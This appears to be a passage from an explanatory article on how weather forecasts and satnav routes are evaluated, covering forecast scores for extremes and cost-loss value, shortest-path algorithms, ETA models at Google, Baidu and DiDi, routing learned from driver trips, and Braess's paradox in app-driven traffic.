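Olivetti and Messori's result was also close. According to a summary by Messori and colleagues, the learned models had smaller errors at short lead times but larger errors after five to seven days. Together, the two studies suggest that learned models of this kind roughly match HRES on unusual weather but that, on a score that ignores false alarms, they do worse relative to HRES as the weather becomes more extreme.

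Atmospheric rivers, long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain, are another case where the ranking depends on the score. Learned models often have smaller errors than HRES for the moisture at each grid point, but HRES is better at producing a band that a detection program classifies as an atmospheric river. The bands in learned forecasts tend to be too small, weak and smooth. This comparison may favour HRES, since scientists designed many of the detection programs for physical models such as HRES.

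Biegert and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers one year, one physical model and three learned ones. The analyses they used to check the forecasts come from the same system as HRES, which arguably favours HRES slightly. Their threshold-weighted score arguably favours models trained on squared error. Aurora's training data included 2018 to 2020, so it contained some temperatures above the archive's records. They calculated confidence intervals as if errors at neighbouring places and times were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They gave no intervals for the information and calibration figures. They also leave open whether a suitable score exists for single forecasts of extremes.

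### What a forecast is for

In a 1993 essay, *What Is a Good Forecast?*, the American meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is agreement between forecasts and the weather that follows. Value is the benefit people get from using a forecast to make decisions.

All the scores so far measure quality, which is how closely forecasts match what happens. Forecasts can also be judged on consistency and value. A forecast is inconsistent if it differs from what the forecaster believes, as when a forecaster exaggerates the danger of floods to protect a reputation. A forecast can also have high quality but no value, for example if it correctly predicts a storm over a stretch of ocean with no ships.

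The standard way to calculate value is the cost-loss rule. Suppose protection against some event costs C and prevents a loss of L. A person who protects pays C whatever happens. A person who doesn't will lose L with probability p, which comes to pL on average. Protection is worth paying for when pL > C, or

p > C / L

Price and colleagues give the example of relief supplies for a heatwave that cost a twentieth of the harm they would prevent. The agency should send them whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%, even though most of the heatwaves it prepares for won't happen. This rule only works if the forecast is calibrated. If a model gives a 3% chance to heatwaves that happen 6% of the time, the agency won't send supplies when it should.

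*MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on rain forecasts for the next six hours, adds up a user's expenses over many cases:

mean expense = [(hits + false alarms) · C + misses · L] / number of cases

Applying this formula to the table of heat records shows how two users can need different models. Suppose that each record costs an unprepared city €100,000, and that the city can prevent the loss by opening cooling centres for €5,000. An event organiser faces the same loss but has to spend €50,000 to prevent it. The figures are total expenses per 1,000 records, in millions of euros.

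| User | C / L | Acts on HRES | Acts on Aurora | Never protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 0.05 | 54.5 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| Event organiser | 0.50 | 123.0 | 92.2 | 100.0 |

The city should use HRES, because one miss would cost it more than many false alarms. The organiser should use Aurora and would be better off with no forecast than with HRES. A user with a ratio of about 0.23 would have the same costs with either model. These numbers combine all land areas and lead times from one to ten days, so no real user faces exactly these numbers, but the example shows that the better model can depend on the user.

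Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, found the same pattern with ECMWF's own models. In some southern European cities, HRES was the better choice where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, while the learned AIFS was better where protection was more expensive. Their calculation can also include losses that build up over consecutive misses and users who stop trusting a service after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often changed which model ranked first.

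The city and the organiser have to choose between models partly because a single forecast gives them both the same warning. With a calibrated ensemble, the city can act at a 5% chance and the organiser at 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared single and ensemble forecasts of unusually warm weather at weather stations one day ahead. A single forecast helped only users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble helped those with ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. Outside these ranges, users did at least as well by always taking precautions or never taking them.

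*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that a forecast is worth most to people whose cost-loss ratio equals the normal frequency of the event. If a flood comes on 5% of days and protection costs 5% of the loss, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so these people have the most to gain from knowing which days are dangerous. An evaluation that reports only a forecast's highest value across all cost-loss ratios therefore gives its value to people with that one ratio, who may not include anyone the forecast is meant for.

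### What a global average hides

Biegert and colleagues repeated their analysis with the oceans and Antarctica included. Over land, HRES had forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, but over the whole globe it forecast 64% fewer than occurred, and its miss rate rose from 47% to 84%. Aurora beat HRES on heat even on the record-only score. The ranking over land is more relevant to someone living inland, but a global average weighted by area gives most of the weight to the sea.

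ECMWF researchers Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) looked for similar differences in the gains from AIFS. In *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, they compared its temperature forecasts for the summer of 2025 with those of the physical model at each grid point. AIFS was better at more than half of the points. In the northern hemisphere, it did best against the physical model over land below 500 metres, perhaps because low-lying land has more weather stations. In the southern hemisphere, the results depended mainly on whether a point was on land or at sea. The results were less closely related to income and urban development, and these weaker patterns seemed to follow from the difference between land and sea.

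*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) splits the errors of six forecasting models by country, region and national income, and finds differences on every measure. But temperatures change more from day to day in Canada than in Indonesia, so a model can have larger errors in Canada and still be more useful there.

Comparisons with a physical model partly get around this problem. According to Messori and colleagues, Olivetti and Messori found that learned models beat HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics but did worse at higher latitudes. A model that beats HRES in the tropics can still forecast poorly for the many poorer countries there. Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, reports that Ciira wa Maina and his team in Kenya found that weather models don't yet work well for Africa. According to Maina, 95% of farming in sub-Saharan Africa depends on sufficient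 rainfall, so better temperature forecasts would not solve the main problem.

### Measuring value directly

The cost-loss rule assumes that people receive the forecast, believe it and act on it correctly. Researchers have to observe people to test this assumption. In *The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues reviewed 175 journal articles and found that most relied on theoretical models. Experiments were the least common type of study, and most of the research came from high-income countries.

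*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It reports a trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, where farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. The researchers randomly chose which villages would receive a forecast of the monsoon's onset, then observed what farmers did with it.

Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies. Those who got good news spent more. Judged by how much people planted, the forecast would have looked harmful to the first group, although cutting back may have saved them from investing in a poor season. The forecast didn't come from one of the learned models discussed here, so the trial supports the value of monsoon forecasts in general but can't show which model farmers should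 use. It does show that a forecast's value depends on what a person already believed. An accurate forecast of a late monsoon may save a season's seed for a farmer who was about to sow, but it is of little use to one who already expected the delay.

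## How does a satnav find the fastest route, and how is it scored?

Unlike a weather forecast, which leaves the decision to the reader, a satnav recommends a route as well as predicting how long the trip will take. Engineers can score the prediction far more easily than the recommendation.

### The shortest route, by hand

Mathematicians call a satnav's road network a graph. It consists of junctions and the stretches of road between them, and each stretch has an edge weight. Suppose a driver wants to get from S to T on this small graph, where A and B are in town and C and D are on a ring road.

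| Stretch | Length (km) | Speed (km/h) | Time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S–A | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| A–B | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| B–T | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| S–C | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| C–D | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| D–T | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| B–D | 3 | 30 | 6 |

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in 1959. His algorithm records the lowest total weight found so far for a route from S to each junction. At every step, it picks the unfinished junction with the lowest total and makes that total final. It then checks whether going through this junction gives any neighbour a lower total. With lengths as edge weights, it runs as follows.

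| Step | Junction finished | Cost (km) | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S | 0 | A gets 2, C gets 6 |
| 2 | A | 2 | B gets 4 |
| 3 | B | 4 | D gets 7, T gets 8 |
| 4 | C | 6 | Nothing (D through C would be 9) |
| 5 | D | 7 | Nothing (T through D would be 10) |
| 6 | T | 8 | The search ends |

The algorithm also records which junction each travel time was calculated from, so it can trace the route back from T through B and A to S. If no edge weight is negative, a junction's final travel time is never too high, because any other route to it would have to pass through an unfinished junction, and all of those already take at least as long to reach.

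### The fastest route

The route through town is 8 km at 30 km/h, which takes 16 minutes. The ring road is 12 km at 60 km/h, which takes 12 minutes. With minutes instead of kilometres as edge weights, the same algorithm returns the ring road rather than the route through town.

| Step | Junction finished | Cost (minutes) | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S | 0 | A gets 4, C gets 6 |
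| 2 | A | 4 | B gets 8 |
| 3 | C | 6 | D gets 9 |
| 4 | B | 8 | T gets 16 (D through B would be 14) |
| 5 | D | 9 | T drops from 16 to 12 |
| 6 | T | 12 | The search ends |

The search is provably optimal for the weights it receives, so the quality of the route depends on what the weights stand for and how well somebody has estimated them. If roadworks slow the ring road to 40 km/h, it takes 18 minutes. A satnav that still assumes 60 km/h will send the driver there anyway, and the driver will lose two minutes. (At any speed above 45 km/h the ring road is still the better choice, so many errors in the weights do no harm.)

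The weights don't have to be average times, and drivers care about other things besides time. Suppose the ring road takes 10 minutes on nine days out of ten and 30 minutes on the tenth, which still averages 12. A driver whose check-in closes in 17 minutes should go through town, which reliably takes 16. But the chance of arriving on time doesn't add up from one stretch to the next as minutes do, so Dijkstra's algorithm can't simply use it as a weight. *Learning Graph-Indexed Trajectory Patterns for Stochastic On-Time Arrival Routing* (2025) gives an example with five junctions in which two routes share their first stretch. How long that stretch takes on a given day helps predict which branch after it is more likely to get the driver there on time, so the best route can depend on how the trip has gone so far.

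### Searching a continent

Real maps are much larger. Baidu's data for Beijing alone contain 2.4 million stretches of road. Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out from the start in every direction, so on a long trip it examines a huge number of junctions nowhere near the route.

A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, directs the search towards the destination. It ranks each junction by the travel time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining. The route it finds is still the fastest as long as the estimate is never too high. Suppose a junction E lies three minutes from S in the wrong direction, and 10 km from T in a straight line. Dijkstra's algorithm would finish E before A, which is four minutes away. But at a top speed of 60 km/h, the trip from E to T would take at least 10 minutes, so A* ranks E at 13 minutes and finds the 12-minute route without searching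 beyond E.

Contraction hierarchies do much of the computation before anyone requests a route. *Shortest Path and Distance Queries on Road Networks* (2012) describes how the method ranks junctions by importance and removes them one by one, starting with the least important. It adds a shortcut between two neighbours of a removed junction if the fastest path between them runs through that junction. In the example, removing A adds a shortcut of 8 minutes from S to B, and removing C adds one of 9 minutes from S to D. For each request, a modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm searches from both ends using the shortcuts, then replaces them with the roads they represent. *A Survey of Shortest-Path Algorithms* (2017) reports that such a search visits only a few hundred junctions on a continental map.

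Shortcuts become outdated when traffic changes. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2014) solves this by ranking the junctions once, without using the edge weights, and then computing shortcuts for new weights within seconds. In a survey of this approach, Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues (2025) found that a well-tuned version performs about as well as its main alternatives. Finding the best route for a given set of weights is therefore largely solved.

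### Where the travel times come from

Most of the data come from phones. *Efficiency of ETA Prediction* (Yan, Johndrow and colleagues, 2023) describes how navigation companies match the location traces of past trips to the road map and calculate how long each vehicle took on each stretch. A simple system averages the trips of the last few minutes if there are enough of them, and otherwise uses the average for that time of the week.

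Live speeds give better travel-time estimates for the road just ahead, but historical speeds are better for a road the driver won't reach for an hour, because a jam there now may have cleared by then. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, tested both on sequences of connected stretches of road in New York, each roughly 2 km long. For vehicles setting out at once, the root mean squared error (RMSE) was 42.3 seconds with live speeds and 48.0 with historical ones. For vehicles setting out an hour later, it rose to 69.6 seconds with live speeds but only to 51.8 with historical ones.

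Google's model uses a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections of a graph. It starts with each stretch's length, road type, live speeds and average speeds over the past 17 weeks. It then repeatedly combines each stretch's numbers with those of the stretches it connects to, so slow traffic on one stretch can raise the predicted time for the next.

Separate networks estimate traffic now and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. Suppose a driver will reach some part of the route in 15 minutes. If the 10-minute network predicts that this part will take four minutes to drive and the 20-minute network predicts six, the ETA includes five minutes for it.

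This model predicts the travel time for a route that another system has already suggested. Even an accurate prediction can't help a driver find a faster route that the other system didn't suggest.

### Results at Google and Baidu

Derrow-Pinion and colleagues compared four methods on a week of trips in January 2021. The figures are the RMSE for whole trips, in seconds.

| City | Live speeds | Historical speeds | Network that ignores connections | Graph neural network |
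| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 130.1 | 154.8 | 119.8 | 118.6 |
| Los Angeles | 154.2 | 171.3 | 139.0 | 138.1 |
| Tokyo | 211.9 | 250.3 | 182.7 | 182.0 |
| Singapore | 127.5 | 138.6 | 109.4 | 108.8 |

The graph neural network's errors were 9% to 15% lower than those of estimates based on live speeds, although both networks had the advantage of fallback models for stretches of road with missing data. Information about which stretches connect accounts for only about a second of the improvement. In a separate test on stored data, adding nearby roads that weren't on the route reduced the error by at most 0.3 seconds.

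Google's best-known result sounds much larger. In Sydney, the new model reduced "negative ETA outcomes" by more than 40% compared with the model it replaced. These are trips on which the ETA was wrong by more than a set threshold, and their number can change by a much larger percentage than the average error. Suppose the threshold is five minutes, and 90 of 100 trips are off by two minutes and the other ten by 5.5. If a new model reduces four of the ten larger errors to 4.9 minutes, negative outcomes fall by 40%, but the average error falls by only about 1%.

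*DuETA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes Baidu's system, which links each stretch of road to its immediate neighbours and to up to five more distant stretches. The distant stretches are two to five steps away along past routes, and their travel times tend to rise and fall with those of the stretch they are linked to. On stored trips in Beijing, the average size of the error, called the mean absolute error (MAE), was 178.4 seconds, compared with 181.9 for Baidu's previous model and 367.4 for adding up historical averages. DuETA's root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight, was 399.1 seconds. That is more than twice its MAE, so the errors on some trips must have been much larger than average.

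The distant links helped most in congestion. In Beijing they lowered the percentage error by 12.2% in congested traffic and 6.6% in normal traffic. In Tianjin the reductions were 17.0% and 5.9%, respectively. This may explain why connections made so little difference in Google's figures, which average over all kinds of traffic. In a one-week live test on about a quarter of Beijing's requests, DuETA also had a lower RMSE than its predecessor, especially during rush hours and on trips of at least 3 km.

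### How the choice of error changes the ETA

Papers on travel times often also report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the time the trip actually took.

| ETA (minutes) | MAE (minutes) | MAPE | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 25% | 50 |
| 15 | 5 | 37.5% | 25 |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 50 |

Squared error is lowest for the average, as it was for the storm in the harbour. The MAE is the same for all three ETAs, while the MAPE is lowest for the shortest one, which makes the driver ten minutes late half the time. DuETA's training minimizes the percentage error for whole routes, but it also includes a different loss for single stretches, which probably limits the bias towards short ETAs. The average is the natural choice for the route search because the average times of the stretches add up to the average time of the route.

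### Travel times since 2025

The ride-hailing company DiDi has since published two systems that it uses in China. Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *DSETA* that irregular congestion, such as jams caused by accidents and holidays, accounted for about 60% of DiDi's major prediction failures in 2024. Their system therefore updates every hour on recent trips, changing only the part of the model that deals with individual roads. Each night, it discards the hourly changes and makes a broader update to the previous night's version, using several weeks of trips, so that it doesn't keep predicting a jam that happened on one day.

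In a test on stored Beijing trips, the mean absolute error of the estimated arrival times was 110.2 seconds. Without the nightly updates, the error was 118.6 seconds, higher than the 114.7 seconds from retraining the whole model once a day. Relying only on the newest data can therefore make arrival estimates less accurate.

DiDi then ran a live A/B test in three cities over two weeks in 2025. The figures are the MAE in seconds.

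| City | Ordinary days, old model | Ordinary days, new model | Holidays, old model | Holidays, new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | 136.8 | 134.6 | 167.6 | 147.4 |
| Wuhan | 121.7 | 121.7 | 143.4 | 141.1 |
| Xi'an | 122.4 | 121.0 | 145.4 | 139.9 |

The headline result is a 6.6% reduction in Beijing, from 150.0 to 140.1 seconds. But six of the 14 days were holidays. If holidays made up one day in ten, the same figures would give a reduction of about 2.9%. Both percentages are correct, but they weight holidays differently.

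*MixTTE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, which adds information about traffic elsewhere in the city to DiDi's existing model. DiDi has used this system since April 2025. In week-long live tests, the MAE fell from 116.7 to 113.4 seconds in one city and from 87.8 to 86.7 seconds in another. The gains were again larger on holidays.

No passenger would notice an average gain of one to three seconds, so both papers also count bad cases, which are ETAs wrong by more than five minutes and more than 20%. Lyu and colleagues' system reduced these from 7.3% to 6.3% of trips in Beijing.

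### Adding up stretches or predicting the whole route

Dijkstra's algorithm needs a time for every stretch, but an ETA model can also predict the time for a longer section or a whole route at once. Google's model predicts one time for each of its 2 km sequences, partly because errors for single stretches can add up. If 20 stretches are each off by two seconds in random directions, the total is typically off by 2 × √20, or about nine seconds. If all the errors go in the same direction, the total is off by 40 seconds.

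Yan and colleagues argue that adding up stretches usually works better anyway, because many more trips cover any one stretch than cover the whole route. In one of their examples, three past trips used the first of two stretches, three used the second, and only one used both. Suppose the travel time on each stretch has a variance of 1, and c is the covariance between the two stretches on the same trip. If the predictions are simple averages of past trips, the variances of their errors are

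adding up stretches: 1/3 + 1/3 + 2c/9

whole route: 1 + 1 + 2c

Adding up stretches is much better when c = 0 (0.67 against 2), but the whole-route average is better when c = −0.9 (0.20 against 0.47). Traffic lights can cause negative covariance, since a driver who stops at a red light on one stretch may get a green light on the next. Yan and colleagues prove that without negative covariances, the best method of adding up stretches is at least as accurate as a wide range of whole-route methods. On large grid networks, even simple methods of adding up stretches come close to the best possible accuracy.

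In experiments by Huang and colleagues, however, neural networks that took in the whole route did better than those that treated stretches separately. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because the whole-route methods in the proofs average similar past trips, whereas a neural network that takes in a whole route can still learn about each stretch from every trip that used it. DuETA combines the approaches by adding up the predicted times for single stretches but also training on the total.

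Jiang and colleagues' comparison on Beijing trips suggests that accuracy depends far more on the information behind each prediction than on whether the model adds up times for separate stretches of road. Adding up historical averages gave a mean absolute error of 181.1 seconds. The error was 134.5 seconds for a neural network that adds up predicted times for single stretches, and 134.0 seconds for DiDi's whole-route network.

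### The road nobody drove

All of these scores compare an ETA with a trip that somebody made. Suppose a satnav predicts 12 minutes by the ring road and 16 through town, and the driver takes the ring road and arrives in 12. The ETA was perfect, but if the town was unusually quiet that day and would have taken 10 minutes, the driver lost two minutes by following the recommendation, and no record shows the loss. When a satnav describes a route as "4 minutes faster", the 4 minutes is the difference between two predictions, and the driver can check only the prediction for the route they take.

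Let p be a predicted time and t the real one, with r for the recommended route and s for the rejected one. The satnav recommends r because p_r is no greater than p_s, so

t_r − t_s ≤ (t_r − p_r) + (p_s − t_s)

The left side is the time the driver loses by following the recommendation. The first bracket is the ETA error, and the second is how much the satnav overestimated the rejected route's travel time. The company can measure only the ETA error from the driver's trip. In the example, the driver lost two minutes, the ETA error was zero and the overestimate was six minutes.

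If enough other drivers went through town at the same time, the company can use their journeys to estimate how long the rejected route would have taken. This works less well on quiet roads. If the predicted time for a side road is too low, the satnav sends drivers there and data from their phones reveals the mistake. But when the prediction is too high, the satnav avoids the road, so few phones report from it and the mistake can last.

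Choosing the lowest prediction also makes ETAs too early. Suppose two routes both take 15 minutes, and each prediction is equally likely to be two minutes too high or two minutes too low, independently of the other. The lower prediction is 13 minutes three times out of four and 17 otherwise, which averages 14. The ETA the driver sees is therefore a minute too early on average, even though the predictions for each route are right on average.

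An A/B test can partly solve the problem of the unobserved route. A company randomly gives drivers routes from either the old system or the new one, then compares their travel times. The groups are otherwise alike, so the difference in average times shows which system recommends faster routes overall. If travel times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the test needs about 80,000 trips in each group for a six-second difference to reach two standard errors. Even then, the company doesn't learn which drivers it gave the slower route, and drivers in the two groups can delay each other because they share the roads.

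The live tests at Baidu and DiDi randomly varied which model predicted the travel time, then measured the error on completed trips. They are good evidence that the ETAs became more accurate, but they don't show that anyone arrived sooner.

### An accurate ETA and a good route

One satnav can have a better ETA score than another and still recommend a worse route. In this example, the route through town always takes 16 minutes, and the ring road takes 9 or 15 minutes with equal probability.

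| Satnav | Route | ETA (minutes) | Average ETA error (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always chooses the predictable road | Town | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Predicts correct averages | Ring road | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Overestimates every road by 50% | Ring road | 18 | 6 | 12 |

The first satnav has a perfect ETA score, but its drivers arrive four minutes later on average. The third has the worst score, but its route is as good as the second's, because overestimating the travel time on every road by the same percentage doesn't change which route is fastest.

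An accurate ETA is still useful in itself. *UME* (2026) reports that complaints about inaccurate ETAs fell by 59% in a 20-day A/B test of a new ETA model at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Someone waiting for dinner wants to know when the food will arrive and doesn't care which road the courier takes. A driver with a flight to catch also needs a good route, because with an accurate ETA for a slow one, the driver would still have to leave home earlier.

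## What does the fastest route leave out?

A satnav with perfect travel times would always find the fastest route, but many drivers would still choose a different one. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) lists tolls, directness and road surface among the things people weigh against arrival time. A route also affects people who didn't choose it, such as other drivers and people who live along it.

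### How often people drive the fastest route

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of choosing a route against trips people had driven. The figures are for car trips worldwide.

| How the system chooses the route | Trips matched exactly | Average overlap with the route driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest predicted travel time | 38.9% | 65.4% |
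| Travel time plus penalties set by hand | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Costs learned from recorded trips | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The penalties cover things that engineers expect drivers to dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. An exact match is a strict test because the average car trip in the data had about 100 stretches of road, and one different turn counts as a miss. The overlap is the number of stretches the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two routes of 100 stretches each share 90, the overlap is 90/110, or 82%.

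Drivers' routes differed from the predicted fastest route on 61% of trips, but some of those drivers may have taken the fastest route available. The predicted travel times came from historical traffic, so a driver who avoided a jam that morning could still count as a mismatch.

### Learning costs from trips

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from what they do. Here it works backwards from the routes people drove to the edge weights that would explain them:

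1. Start with a cost for each stretch, based on travel time and the hand-set penalties.
2. Calculate how likely drivers would be to take each route if these costs were right.
3. Compare the result with the recorded trips. Lower the cost of stretches that people used more often than predicted, and raise the cost of those they used less often.
4. Repeat with more trips.

In the simplest version, the probability of a route is

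P(route) = exp(−cost of route) / Σ exp(−cost), with the sum running over every possible route

Suppose a motorway takes 12 minutes and a country road 13, and each route's penalty starts out equal to its travel time in minutes. The formula gives the country road a probability of 27%. If 60% of drivers take it, training changes the penalties until the country road's is lower by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Compared with the country road, the motorway is then treated as 1.41 minutes worse than its travel time alone would suggest.

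The trips don't show why drivers chose their routes. Drivers may dislike the lorries or the toll, or enjoy the view from the country road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of costs can produce the same routes.

Considering every route is slow on a map with hundreds of millions of stretches of road. The model therefore compares alternatives for only about the next ten stretches, then assumes that the driver takes the route with the lowest total weight from there. It trained 70% faster than a model that considered all routes to the end, and matched slightly more trips. After training, the system stores the learned weight of each stretch, and an ordinary route search uses these weights in place of travel times.

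Most of the improvement came from adjusting individual roads. In nine metropolitan areas, routes chosen using the hand-set penalties matched 42.7% of car trips. Learning weights for general features such as speed limit and surface raised this to 45.5%, or 46.3% with a neural network. Giving every stretch of road its own adjustable correction raised it to 49.3%, and combining these corrections with the neural network raised it to 50.3%.

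Some of the corrections fix errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The satnav would have sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, but the trips showed that people drove straight through, and training lowered the penalty on the gated stretch. This improved the route but revealed little about what drivers prefer.

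For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the hand-set penalties matched slightly fewer trips than travel time alone (44.8% against 45.1%), while the learned costs matched 55.6%. The engineers' intuitions about what people dislike were apparently a poor guide to how riders behave.

### Preference or obedience?

Google recorded all these trips while people were using the app's navigation. A match may therefore show that people liked a route, or only that they followed the app's directions.

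Suppose the app recommends route X to 100 drivers, and 40 of them follow whatever it recommends. Of the 60 who choose for themselves, 35 take route Y and 25 take X. A new model tested on these trips would match 65 of them if it recommended X and only 35 if it recommended Y, even though most of the drivers who chose for themselves took Y. Keyboards have the same problem when an accepted suggestion counts as a correct prediction.

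Barnes and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, though they acknowledge more generally that the model will learn some preferences people don't have if the trip records are flawed. They also mention that Google Maps typically returns about five candidate routes to other software that requests directions, and that the route a person drove was often not among them. This suggests that drivers don't always follow the app, but a driver can also end up on an unlisted route by missing a turn, or because the app changed its recommendation on the way.

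The corrections for individual roads are probably the most exposed to this problem. The worldwide model has 360 million adjustable values, enough to learn which particular roads the app used to recommend. A cleaner test would randomly assign drivers to routes from the old or the new model and count how many leave the recommended route. Trips by people who weren't using navigation would also help, though those people may know the area better.

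### When everyone takes the fastest route

The best route for one driver can slow others down. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can therefore make journeys slower. In a standard version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre, through either junction P or junction Q.

| Stretch | Time (minutes) |
| --- | --- |
| Suburb–P | Number of drivers on it / 100 |
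| P–centre | 45 |
| Suburb–Q | 45 |
| Q–centre | Number of drivers on it / 100 |

Drivers split evenly between the two routes, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a link from P to Q that takes almost no time to cross. The first driver to use it reaches the centre in 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 drivers use it, the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching back, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

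Researchers call this selfish routing because each driver takes the route that is fastest for them. They measure how much time it wastes with the price of anarchy, which is the average travel time under selfish routing divided by the lowest average that coordination could achieve. The lowest average here is 64.7 minutes, with 500 drivers on the link and 1,750 on each old route. The price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or 1.24.

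The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio can never exceed 4/3 if the time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Two roads are enough to reach the limit. Suppose one always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road and need 60 minutes. If half of them took the first, the average would be 45. Real delays rise more steeply once a road is nearly full, which raises the limit. If delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, a common assumption in traffic engineering, the limit is about 2.15.

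Some studies of navigation apps also measure regret, the time a driver could have saved by switching to the fastest available route. In Braess's example, regret is a misleading measure of how well the roads work.

| Situation | Average trip (minutes) | Average regret (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the link opens | 65 | 0 |
| Link open, nobody uses it yet | 65 | 25 |
| Everyone takes the fastest route | 80 | 0 |
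| Best coordinated arrangement | 64.7 | 19.7 |

If a satnav sent all 4,000 drivers over the link with an ETA of 80 minutes, the ETA would be exactly right, and no driver could arrive sooner by ignoring the satnav. The coordinated arrangement is faster on average, but 3,500 drivers take 67.5 minutes while the 500 on the link take only 45. A company that judged its satnav by whether each driver got the fastest available route would therefore reject the coordinated arrangement.

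### Apps on real streets

The field evidence on navigation apps mostly concerns cut-through traffic, which leaves a main road to use local streets. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes Leonia, a small New Jersey town. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through its narrow streets, and residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

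Measurements near Los Angeles suggest a similar change. Traffic on one exit of the I-210 motorway tripled between 2014 and 2017, and travel times on some local alternatives became about equal to those on the motorway, as one would expect if many drivers switch to whichever route is fastest. The measurements can't show how many drivers were following an app, and neither case includes a comparison with the same streets without apps.

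Simulations allow that comparison because researchers can choose how many drivers use navigation. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane, 2021) reviewed earlier work and found that most such studies modelled a single corridor or a small network, and that congestion rose with the number of app users.

Luca Pappalardo, Giuliano Cornacchia and their team ran a larger simulation covering Milan, Rome and Florence, according to Contropiano's *Google Maps peggiora il traffico?* (2026). They combined real mobility data with routes from the main navigation services and varied the share of drivers who followed those routes from 0% to 100%. In light traffic, navigation generally reduced emissions. In rush hour, it reduced them only when few drivers followed it, and total CO2 emissions often rose again when more than about 60% did. When every driver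 followed the recommendations, the variety of roads in use fell by up to 14%.

The result depended on whether the roads that received the extra traffic had room for it. Florence's ring road did, while Rome's was already full. In the simulation, traffic also shifted from central neighbourhoods to main roads further out, where incomes tend to be lower. Pappalardo regards the resulting unfairness as a plausible hypothesis, but the study didn't measure it directly.

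### How live traffic information can help

An app with live data also helps selfish drivers avoid a jam before they reach it, which they can't do well without one. Li, McAfee and colleagues at Google simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps cut its users' travel time by 6.5% on average, and by 12.5% for those it gave a different route from their original one. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the savings for users don't show how everyone else was affected.

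*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues, 2024) simulated drivers who change route during the trip alongside others who don't. Traffic improved when between 30% and 60% of drivers changed route on the app's advice. This fits the Italian results reasonably well. A jam eases when a moderate number of drivers leave it, but if nearly all of them move to the same road, they create another jam there.

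The potential gain also depends on traffic. In *Routing Around the Queue* (2026), simulated vehicles could take a direct road or a bypass that was 6% longer. In heavy traffic, queues raised the time on the direct road from 161 to 339 seconds, and diverting vehicles produced a measurable improvement across the whole fleet. In light traffic, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

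These studies show that a navigation app's effect on traffic can change from good to bad as more people use it, even if its predictions for each driver remain equally accurate. They measure different things on different networks, so they don't support a general verdict on navigation apps, and the 60% figure may not hold in other cities.

### Adding other costs to the weights

A route search will minimize any cost that engineers can assign to a stretch of road. They could, for example, use

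weight = travel time + a · fuel + b · accident risk + c · delay to other drivers

where a, b and c state how many minutes a unit of each is worth.

In Braess's example, if x drivers use one of the variable roads, another driver delays each of them by 1/100 of a minute, or x/100 minutes in total. Adding this delay to the driver's own x/100 minutes doubles the road's weight. In the best coordinated arrangement, 2,250 drivers use each variable road, so each of these roads has a weight of 45 and all three routes have a total weight of 90. No driver can then switch to a route with a lower weight, so the coordinated arrangement results even when each driver searches only for their own lowest-weight route.

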